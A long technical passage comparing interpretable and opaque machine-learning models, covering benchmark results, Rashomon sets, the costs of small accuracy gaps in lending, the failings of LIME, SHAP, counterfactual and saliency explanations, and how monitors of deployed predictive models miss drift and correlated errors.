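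Laub and colleagues were testing their own model, so their result needs some caution. Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons published with a new model can unintentionally favour it. Burning Cost's *gam vs nam insurance pricing decision guide* (2026), a blog post for pricing teams, describes Doohan and colleagues' review of 143 papers. Between 76 and 97 per cent of the variation in the models' relative performance came from differences between papers. Papers also differ in their datasets, so the post goes too far in concluding that an insurer's own comparison may mostly reveal which analyst tried harder. Still, an insurer should at least give both models the same tuning budget.

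TabArena includes a small test of the explainable boosting machine, an additive model, run by people who had not developed it. The task was to predict the health insurance expenses of 1,338 people. The explainable boosting machine had a typical error of 4,499, the lowest of any single model, compared with 6,085 for linear regression. The error of boosted trees was within half a per cent of the explainable boosting machine's, which is too close to establish a winner with so few people. Insurers have a particular reason to care about small gaps, because a competitor that estimates risks slightly better can offer lower prices to the customers they overcharge.

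### Rashomon sets and noisy outcomes

Rudin's explanation for such close results is the Rashomon set. Formally, it is

R(ε) = { *f* in F : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(*f*\*) + ε }

where F is the family of models under consideration, *f*\* is the best of them, and ε is the extra loss that someone is willing to accept. If the best model misclassifies 20 per cent of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 21 per cent.

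Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that a Rashomon set that makes up a large share of F probably contains a simple model. If the set contains 1 per cent of the models in F, and F includes 500 simple models scattered at random, the chance that none of them is in the set is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent.

Simple models are not a random sample, so the researchers also prove a version of the result that doesn't treat them as one. It assumes that the Rashomon set includes a neighbourhood of similar models, that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, and that small changes in a model's predictions cause only small changes in its loss. Under these assumptions, at least one simple model must lie inside the neighbourhood.

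Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* why the set of accurate models might be large in fields like lending and criminal justice, where outcomes are noisy. For example, one of two borrowers with identical records may lose her job and default. Noise makes a model's measured accuracy vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models tend to do worse on new cases than on the training data. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler family of models, and accurate models usually make up a larger share of a simpler family.

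Noise also hides differences between models. If a random fraction ρ of yes-or-no outcomes flips, a model with a true error of *L* will have a measured error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*L*

When ρ is 0.2, models with true errors of 10 and 14 per cent would have measured errors of 26 and 28.4 per cent. The gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4, so more models fall within any fixed ε.

The TabArena results partly fit this theory. Accuracy gaps are small on the lending data, where much depends on events that nobody recorded. They are large on the data for wind tunnel tests of aircraft wing sections, where the noise being predicted closely follows physical laws. The additive model's typical error on the noise data was 1.94 decibels, compared with 1.07 for the best opaque model.

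Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest that when many different algorithms are about equally accurate, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. The coupon data fit this suggestion less well. Boosted trees and several neural networks all scored between 0.841 and 0.852, but the additive model reached only 0.807. A readable model of another form might do better, but the theory doesn't identify which form to try or how long the search would take. It also doesn't guarantee that a mathematically simple model would make sense to a loan officer. The theorems apply only under conditions that are hard to check for a large family of models.

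### What fixed datasets leave out

Each of these comparisons gives every model the same fixed table of data, so they don't measure the gains Rudin expects when people read a model and correct faults in the data. Erickson and colleagues tested the models without *feature engineering*, the work of turning raw data into better inputs, and acknowledge that it could raise accuracy and change the ranking. A model can even score higher on a benchmark by learning a fault in the data, as with the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

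But analysts can also improve the inputs of a black box and find some faults by checking the data directly. To measure the benefit of readability, researchers could give two teams the same raw data and the same amount of time, let only one use opaque models, and test the results on later cases. The benchmarks here don't do this. TabArena also excludes data that analysts would have to split by date, although a lender always trains on past borrowers to predict future ones.

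The claim that there is no trade-off also assumes that someone has prepared meaningful inputs. On a TabArena dataset that describes molecules with 1,024 numerical inputs, the additive model's typical error was 0.853, compared with 0.734 for the best opaque model. A chemist might be able to condense those inputs into a few informative ones, but that would take expert time that the opaque model doesn't need. Training can also take considerably more computing time, as Billa and colleagues found for methods that explicitly search for compact models.

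### What a gap of 0.01 costs

AUC doesn't measure how many cases a model will miss at a particular cut-off. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained several versions of an additive model to predict high incomes. One had an AUC of 0.929, missed 646 high earners and raised 378 false alarms. Another had an AUC of 0.930 but missed 859 high earners and raised 181 false alarms. The second model's scores had shifted, so the same 50 per cent cut-off flagged fewer people. A fair comparison sets the cut-offs so that both models have the same false positive rate.

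The following invented example does this for a lender, under these assumptions:

- In one year, 100,000 people apply for a loan of €10,000, and 5,000 of them would default.
- The lender loses half the loan when someone defaults.
- An opaque model has an AUC of 0.80 and a readable one has 0.79.
- The lender sets each cut-off so that it refuses 10 per cent of the 95,000 people who would repay.
- The scores of defaulters and of repayers follow two bell curves of equal width.

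Under the last assumption, the share of defaulters whom the lender refuses is

recall = Φ( √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Defaulters refused | 2,318 | 2,220 |
| Defaulters who get a loan | 2,682 | 2,780 |
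| Losses | €13.4 million | €13.9 million |

Both models wrongly refuse 9,500 people. The readable one lets through about 100 more bad loans, which cost roughly €0.5 million and raise losses by 3.7 per cent. The result depends on the cut-off, and at a false positive rate of 1 or 50 per cent the difference in recall would be about one percentage point instead of two. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a model with a lower AUC can be better at the cut-off a lender uses.

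With a gap of 0.002, as on the home equity data, the lender would make about 20 more bad loans and lose an extra €100,000. The readable model would make up the difference if staff, by reading it, found one fault whose correction prevented 20 defaults a year. With a gap of 0.045, as on the coupon data, the lender would make about 500 more bad loans and lose an extra €2.5 million, so staff would have to find much bigger faults to offset the loss.

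## Explanation layers and where they misreport the model

A lender that keeps an opaque model for its extra accuracy still has to tell applicants and staff why it refused someone. It can add an explanation layer for this, and four kinds are common: local surrogates, Shapley values, counterfactuals and, for images, saliency maps. An invented credit model shows how the first three differ. It looks only at whether an applicant uses most of her credit card limit and whether she recently missed a payment:

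| Applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 2% |
| High card use only | 6% |
| Recent missed payment only | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15 per cent, so it refuses only people with both problems. This whole model fits in a table, but with hundreds of inputs there would be too many combinations to list, and the lender would want a short explanation for each applicant.

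### Local surrogates

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates an opaque one near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME. It takes one case and works with any model that the user can run on made-up cases:

1. Describe the case through parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
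2. Switch off random parts to make thousands of variants, and run the model on each.
3. Give more weight to variants that are similar to the original.
4. Fit a linear model *g* that uses only a few of the parts.

The last step looks for the *g* with the lowest value of

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *f* is the opaque model, *x* is the original case, *z* is a variant, and *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*. The user receives a short list of parts, each with a positive or negative weight.

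The width σ controls how quickly variants lose influence as they become less similar to the case being explained, and it can change the result a lot. Suppose LIME explains the refusal of an applicant with both problems. If σ is so large that all four combinations count equally, card use gets a weight of 12 percentage points and the missed payment gets 16. These weights rise to 20 and 24 when σ is so small that the variant with neither problem hardly counts.

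### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from a baseline output and divides the gap between it and the output for one case among the inputs. It borrows a formula from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned together. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) )

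*F* is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the expected output given only the inputs in *S*. The fraction in front makes φᵢ an average over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

The two problems in the credit model can be added in only two orders. If high card use is added first, it raises the risk from the baseline of 2 per cent to 6 per cent, or 4 points. If it is added after the missed payment, it raises the risk from 10 to 30 per cent, or 20 points. Its share is the average of the two, 12 points. The missed payment adds 8 points when it comes first and 24 when it comes second, so its share is 16 points. The two shares add up to the 28-point rise from 2 to 30 per cent.

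Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that it contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

None of these conditions concerns what happens when the applicant changes something. If she reduced only her card use, her risk would fall from 30 to 10 per cent, a drop of 20 points, although SHAP attributes 12 points to card use. If only the missed payment were removed, her risk would fall by 24 points. The two reductions add up to 44 points because 16 points of risk arise only when both problems are present, so fixing either one eliminates all 16. SHAP assigns half of those 16 points to each problem.

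The explanation also depends on the baseline the user chooses, which is often the average over past cases. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who has also missed a payment but uses her card little, card use gets 20 points and the missed payment gets none, even though removing it would lower the risk by 24 points. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in neural networks, where an input that looks relevant with one baseline can look irrelevant with another.

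*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this is a general problem. The theorems cover SHAP and other methods whose shares add up to the model's output and for which adding two models adds their shares. Without knowing more about the model, users of these methods cannot in general do better than guessing how its output responds to a change in an input. Raising an input with a positive share may not raise the output, and an input with a share of zero may still affect it.

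### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. The method takes the person's data and searches for the smallest change *v* for which

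decision(*x* + *v*) ≠ decision(*x*)

while all other inputs stay as they are. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without requiring the company to reveal its model.

In the credit example, the lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with low card use, or that she would have got it without the missed payment, which she can no longer change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. They also suggest combining changes that belong together, such as a higher income and a different job.

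### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map that shows the user how much each pixel of an image matters to a neural network's score for a class, such as "husky". *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the basic version. This method requires the image, the class and access to the inside of the network. It calculates the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the class score *S* changes when each pixel of the image *x* changes slightly.

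Such maps are often noisy, and researchers have developed many variants. *SmoothGrad* adds noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. *GradCAM* uses a late layer of the network to highlight whole regions. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values while tracing the score back to the pixels, which gives sharp and convincing pictures.

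### Surrogates that disagree with the model

A surrogate can be wrong even about the case it is meant to explain. The LIME model with weights of 12 and 16 predicts a risk of 26 per cent for the refused applicant, whose actual score is 30, and of minus 2 per cent for someone with neither problem. No linear formula can match all four risks, because the two problems reinforce each other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even near the case, and they suggest telling users how well the surrogate fits. They also note that the parts chosen for the explanation may be unable to express the model's reason. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", switching patches of the image on and off won't reveal that it relies on the sepia tone.

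When researchers tested LIME on small decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words per review, it found more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. But they could calculate this figure only because they could read those models. According to *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the established tests of faithfulness typically need known correct answers or artificial data, or they evaluate one model at a time, which limits their use on real data.

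LIME also draws its variants at random, so *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats LIME's output as an uncertain estimate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP on artificial data and found SHAP more stable and quicker to compute. But stability doesn't solve the problem in the credit example, where SHAP would give 12 points for card use every time.

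A poor surrogate can lead to a serious accusation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after controlling for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model can't reproduce a curved effect of age, so its race term may capture some of the age effect it misses, even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

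Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who legally challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, which did not produce the decision. This argument applies better to LIME than to counterfactuals, which a court could check against the model itself.

### Test inputs unlike any real case

LIME and SHAP both depend on how the model responds to made-up cases. To compute *v*(*S*), most SHAP software keeps the applicant's values for the inputs in *S* and fills in the rest from other people's records, as if all inputs were independent. A 22-year-old may then be given someone else's 30-year credit history. Such a case fails the validity condition for faithful explanations, but the model's output for it is still included in the average.

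Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that SHAP values sometimes give no information about a model's predictions for real people. In their setting, two inputs are always equal in real data. Two models can then make the same prediction for every real case and still get different SHAP values, because they differ on input combinations that never occur.

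Lundberg and Lee originally defined *v*(*S*) with realistic combinations of inputs and offered independence as a way to simplify the calculation. But their definition can give a share of the output to inputs the model ignores. If a model uses only age, knowing the length of someone's credit history still changes the expected output, so credit history gets a share. Users therefore have to choose between accepting this problem and testing the model on people who couldn't exist.

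All of this can happen when everyone is honest. A dishonest operator can also make the explanations of a discriminatory model look innocent.

### Methods that contradict one another

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had received two explanations, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and one in which it counted against refusal.

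The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients. One of their models was a neural network that used seven inputs to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for some defendants.

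The methods disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs, and more still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods were compared by patch or by pixel. LIME and SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, had a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

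Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the credit example, 12 points is the correct figure for card use's share of the gap from the baseline, and 20 points is the correct figure for the effect of a change in card use. A gradient measures a third quantity, the effect of a very small change. But a loan officer who sees two bar charts with "importance" on the axis can't tell that they measure different things, or which of them, if either, would help her decide.

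### Saliency maps that survive random weights

In 2018, researchers choosing a saliency method had little to go on except whether its maps looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until the network had lost everything it had learned. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change completely.

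When researchers randomised layers of the model, the maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM gave practically the same maps as before. With integrated gradients, a bird's shape was still visible after several layers had been randomised, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the class.

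In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training data, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model, produces very similar pictures.

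Later work made the results for particular methods less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and the maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the weights, as they should.

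Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. The map can still leave out most of what a user wants to know. In Rudin's example, saliency maps of one photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. They show which parts of the picture the network used as evidence, but not how it used them.

### Equally accurate models with opposite explanations

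A lender usually has several equally accurate models to choose from. Suppose a second credit model predicts a risk of 2 per cent for applicants with neither problem, 12 for high card use alone, 4 for a missed payment alone and 30 for both. With the 15 per cent limit, it makes the same decisions as the first model. But its SHAP values are 18 points for card use and 10 for the missed payment, so the main reason for the refusal changes from the missed payment to high card use.

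In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained neural networks on German credit data, varying only details such as the random starting weights. On average, two networks with similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important inputs. The researchers also proved that for any yes-or-no model, another model can give all the same answers but have almost any chosen gradients, except close to the boundary between yes and no. Only the sign of the score determines the answer, so the score can rise and fall freely as long as it stays on the same side of zero.

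Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the pairs of models that made the same predictions, the SHAP values ranked the inputs very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5). For one defendant, the main factor was prior convictions (38 per cent) with boosted trees and age (42 per cent) with logistic regression. Models of the same type agreed much more often. A linear model can't represent two inputs reinforcing each other, so it spreads their joint effect over other inputs, and more data doesn't change this.

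Thackshanaramana's results show that an applicant's "main reason" can depend on a choice of model that had no effect on her decision. Advice on what to change also depends on that choice, so a counterfactual may no longer hold after the lender replaces its model. The results don't show that the explanations were wrong. The models compared chose the same class, but such models can still calculate different risks in different ways, and SHAP may have reported this correctly. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also cautions that a difference in SHAP values doesn't prove that two models work differently.

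Readable models have the same problem, since two equally accurate rule lists can refuse a person for different reasons, though an applicant can at least see which list the lender uses. For opaque models, Black and colleagues suggest letting about ten networks vote and giving no answer when the vote is too close. In most of their tests, this left 1 to 5 per cent of cases undecided. Combining the networks also increased the agreement between explanations, roughly doubling it on average.

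### When a local explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because people use explanations of single cases to understand models that may be arbitrarily complicated. They test this idea with a minimal requirement, that an explanation must reveal something about how the model treats other people. Suppose someone knows the type of model, such as a decision tree, and its prediction for one person. Let *P* be the set of all models of this type that would make that prediction, and *E* the subset that would also produce the explanation given. The explanation is *informative* if, on a large enough random sample of other people, there is some chance that the models in *E* allow fewer patterns of predictions than those in *P*.

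| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known depth limit |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Trees of any depth, all continuous functions | Trees with a known depth limit |
| Closest possible counterfactual | None of these | All of these |

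The proof for SHAP uses the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with that person. A tree of unlimited depth can isolate any number of other people in tiny boxes and predict anything in each box without affecting those outputs. Every pattern of predictions for these people that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it, and even after a thousand explanations.

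The closest counterfactual is better because it also guarantees that everyone nearer to the applicant than that point gets the same decision as the applicant. Ordinary software searches for a nearby point without proving it is the closest. With a complicated model, someone told £45,000 would be enough could earn £46,000 and be refused again.

These are worst-case results about what a person can conclude with certainty. Training may rarely produce such contrived trees, and Günther and colleagues leave open what people could conclude with high probability. Their positive results are also modest, since an explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all. They recommend giving people additional information, such as how stable the model is around their case.

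This partly supports Rudin, because explanations become reliable as models become simpler, and a very simple model needs no explanation layer. But a tree with a depth limit of 20 can have a million leaves, too many for anyone to read, and SHAP would still be informative about it in this minimal sense.

### Exact answers and finding bugs

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it does exactly what its definition promises and that the mistake lies in reading something else into it. For a linear model with independent inputs, the share of input *j* is

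φⱼ = *w*ⱼ × (*x*ⱼ − average of *x*ⱼ)

where *w*ⱼ is its weight. If each percentage point of card use adds 0.1 points of risk, an applicant at 80 per cent where the average is 30 gets a share of 5 points, and bringing her card use down to the average would lower her risk by exactly 5 points. The same holds for additive models, where the share is the height of the input's curve at her value minus its average height. So the share predicts the effect of this change whenever inputs don't influence each other's effects. But people can already read these models, unless they have very many terms.

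Explanations also have a good record in finding bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, it was right only 57.3 per cent of the time. A version trained without many of these misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69 per cent). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier, but online workers with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing LIME's explanations.

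In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

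The students saw the same photographs twice, so part of the improvement may come from the second look. The classifier was also unusually bad, and the flaw was easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted the snow. An unexpected fault in a credit model, where every input looks relevant, would be harder to spot.

Still, a developer can tolerate an unreliable explanation because she can test it. If LIME suggests that a classifier relies on message headers, she can remove them, retrain the classifier and measure the result on new pages, so a false lead wastes an afternoon. An applicant who gets the wrong reason for a refusal has no test data that would show her the mistake, and she may spend a year correcting something that made little difference.

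## Monitoring layers and how they fail

A developer can test a doubtful explanation by changing the model, but someone first has to notice a problem. Operators use monitors to detect problems. A monitor for a predictive model may check whether new inputs resemble the training data, send uncertain cases to people, track results over time, or compare the model's predictions with those of a second model.

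### Checks on the inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "novelty rejection" for declining to make a prediction on a case unlike any in the training data, such as a 95-year-old applicant when nobody in the data was over 80.

Other checks compare whole groups of cases. Financial firms often use the Population Stability Index (PSI), which sorts cases into bins:

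PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of training cases in bin *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the share of recent cases. If the share of applicants under 30 rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the PSI is 0.2 × ln(2) − 0.2 × ln(0.75), or about 0.196. Firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift, so this change would fall just short of raising an alarm. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that such thresholds have no theoretical basis or known error rates.

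A shift in the inputs may also be harmless, for instance if the model is equally accurate for younger and older applicants. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), practitioners use input drift as a stand-in for lost accuracy even though the two correlate only weakly.

Photographs have no named fields to compare, so many monitors rely on features the model itself has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a monitor could detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far their features were from those of the training pictures. Its AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs. Larger models and extra training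 on unusual pictures don't solve this problem, because nobody knows in advance which features will be needed to detect the next unfamiliar input.

### Chow's rule for passing cases to people

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the model's most probable answer isn't probable enough. Chow's rule, from 1970, derives the threshold from costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case to a person costs *c*, which is less than 0.5. If the most probable answer has probability *p*, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Passing the case on is at least as cheap when

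*p* ≤ 1 − *c*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2. With two possible outcomes, the model then decides only when the probability of one of them is above 80 per cent, and people review every case with a predicted risk from 20 to 80 per cent. If review becomes cheaper and *c* falls to 0.1, people review every case from 10 to 90 per cent. This version of the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. A lender would have to adjust it, because a bad loan usually costs more than a lost customer.

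The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong. The rule accepts a wrong answer if the classifier gives it a high probability. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks, which may confidently label a dog as a truck because its probabilities only compare those two classes. A confidence threshold is therefore better at finding borderline examples of familiar classes than at finding unfamiliar inputs.

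### Results over time and second opinions

Operators can also compare predictions with what happened later. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations that are too small to stand out individually:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − expected value − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest result and *k* is an allowance for chance. Suppose a lender expects 50 defaults a month, sets *k* at 5, and wants an alarm when *S* reaches 15. One month with 58 defaults could easily be chance, but if there are 58 every month, *S* rises by 3 each time and the alarm goes off in the fifth month. Researchers have applied such charts to clinical AI, though *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* found only a few recent reports of monitoring in routine operation.

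A second model can raise an alarm before the results arrive. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the researchers describe a method called D3M, which works in three stages:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single one.
2. Take samples of familiar cases, draw many alternative sets of predictions from that range, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main prediction. Repeating this shows how much disagreement is normal.
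3. Calculate the same figure for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95 per cent of the normal values.

D3M relies on the idea that if versions of a model fit the training data equally well but disagree on a new case, the training data did not settle the answer for that case. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on images and hospital records, including a task to predict which patients would die within 14 days. D3M detected harmful shifts in the data about as well as competing methods and raised few false alarms when shifts were harmless. But its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and it can't detect a mistake that all the versions share. The versions differ only in the last layer, so they mostly agree, and the researchers had to add randomness to make them more varied.

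### Rare errors and limited staff

Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions, of which 100 are serious errors. A monitor with 90 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 1 per cent would sort them like this:

| | Serious errors | Other decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8 per cent. If staff have time to review 300 alarms and choose them at random, they catch about 25 errors (300 × 90 / 1,089). Recall therefore falls from 90 per cent for the monitor alone to about 25 per cent for the monitor and staff together. This is still far better than reviewing 300 random decisions without a monitor, which would contain 0.3 errors on average. For half of the alarms to be real at the monitor's 90 per cent recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent.

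Staff who find nothing wrong in eleven alarms out of twelve may also stop taking them seriously, a familiar complaint about sepsis alerts in hospitals. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 15 of which reported problems with thresholds or alert quality. One failure can set off many alarms, and the review lists merging these duplicates as an unsolved problem.

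An operator can reduce the load by ranking alarms, so that staff start with the most likely or most harmful errors. It can also add a second check. If this check keeps 90 per cent of the real errors among the alarms and 10 per cent of the false alarms, about 181 alarms remain, 81 of them real. Staff can review them all and would catch 81 errors instead of 25. But this calculation assumes that the second check works as well as usual on the harmless cases that the first one flagged. If the same features trigger both checks, many more false alarms will remain.

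### Monitors that miss the same errors

Operators make a similar assumption when they run two monitors side by side to catch more errors. If each misses 10 per cent of errors and the misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the same errors escape both, they still miss 10 per cent together, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, two monitors that each miss a share *m* both miss

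*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *m* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, this is 5.5 per cent, more than five times the figure for independent monitors.

Software engineers had faced this problem decades earlier with *N-version programming*, in which several people independently write a program to the same specification and the system uses the majority output. The method's promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers did not allow the students to discuss the task with one another, and accepted only programs that passed 200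 random tests.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked 28th program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those tests eight programs failed.

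Some parts of the task led several programmers to make the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically sound but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. A shared education doesn't seem to explain these mistakes, since every common fault the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities.

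The experiment covered one small task, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to others. They conclude only that calculations that assume versions fail independently can overstate reliability, not that multiple versions are useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, which makes the question topical again.

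Two monitors trained on the same data may have even more in common than two programs written to the same specification. An operator can try to make them differ, for example by having one check the application form while the other tracks repayments. It can also plant known errors and count how many both monitors miss. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of 500 planted errors, both should miss about 5 of the same errors if they fail independently, and about 27 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

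Such a test becomes impractical when the monitors are extremely reliable. Two independent monitors that each miss one error in 10,000 would both miss only one in 100 million, so a tester would need about 100 million planted errors to expect a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability.

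### Late outcomes and hidden drift

A lender can't chart defaults until they happen, which takes months. Customers usually report card fraud within days or weeks, while some medical outcomes take years to appear. Solozobov calls this delay the *blind period*. Some outcomes are never known, such as whether the people a lender refused would have repaid.

Models often get worse over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this doesn't mean 91 per cent of medical tools will decline.

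*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) distinguishes *feature drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the outcomes that go with the same inputs. If interest rates rise, people with the same incomes and debts as last year's borrowers may default twice as often. Their applications look normal, so an input check won't detect the change. Solozobov added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 card transactions and tried to detect it without using the outcomes. A combination of indirect measures detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but missed it when only the link between inputs and fraud changed. Fraudsters can exploit this gap by making their transactions look like ordinary ones.

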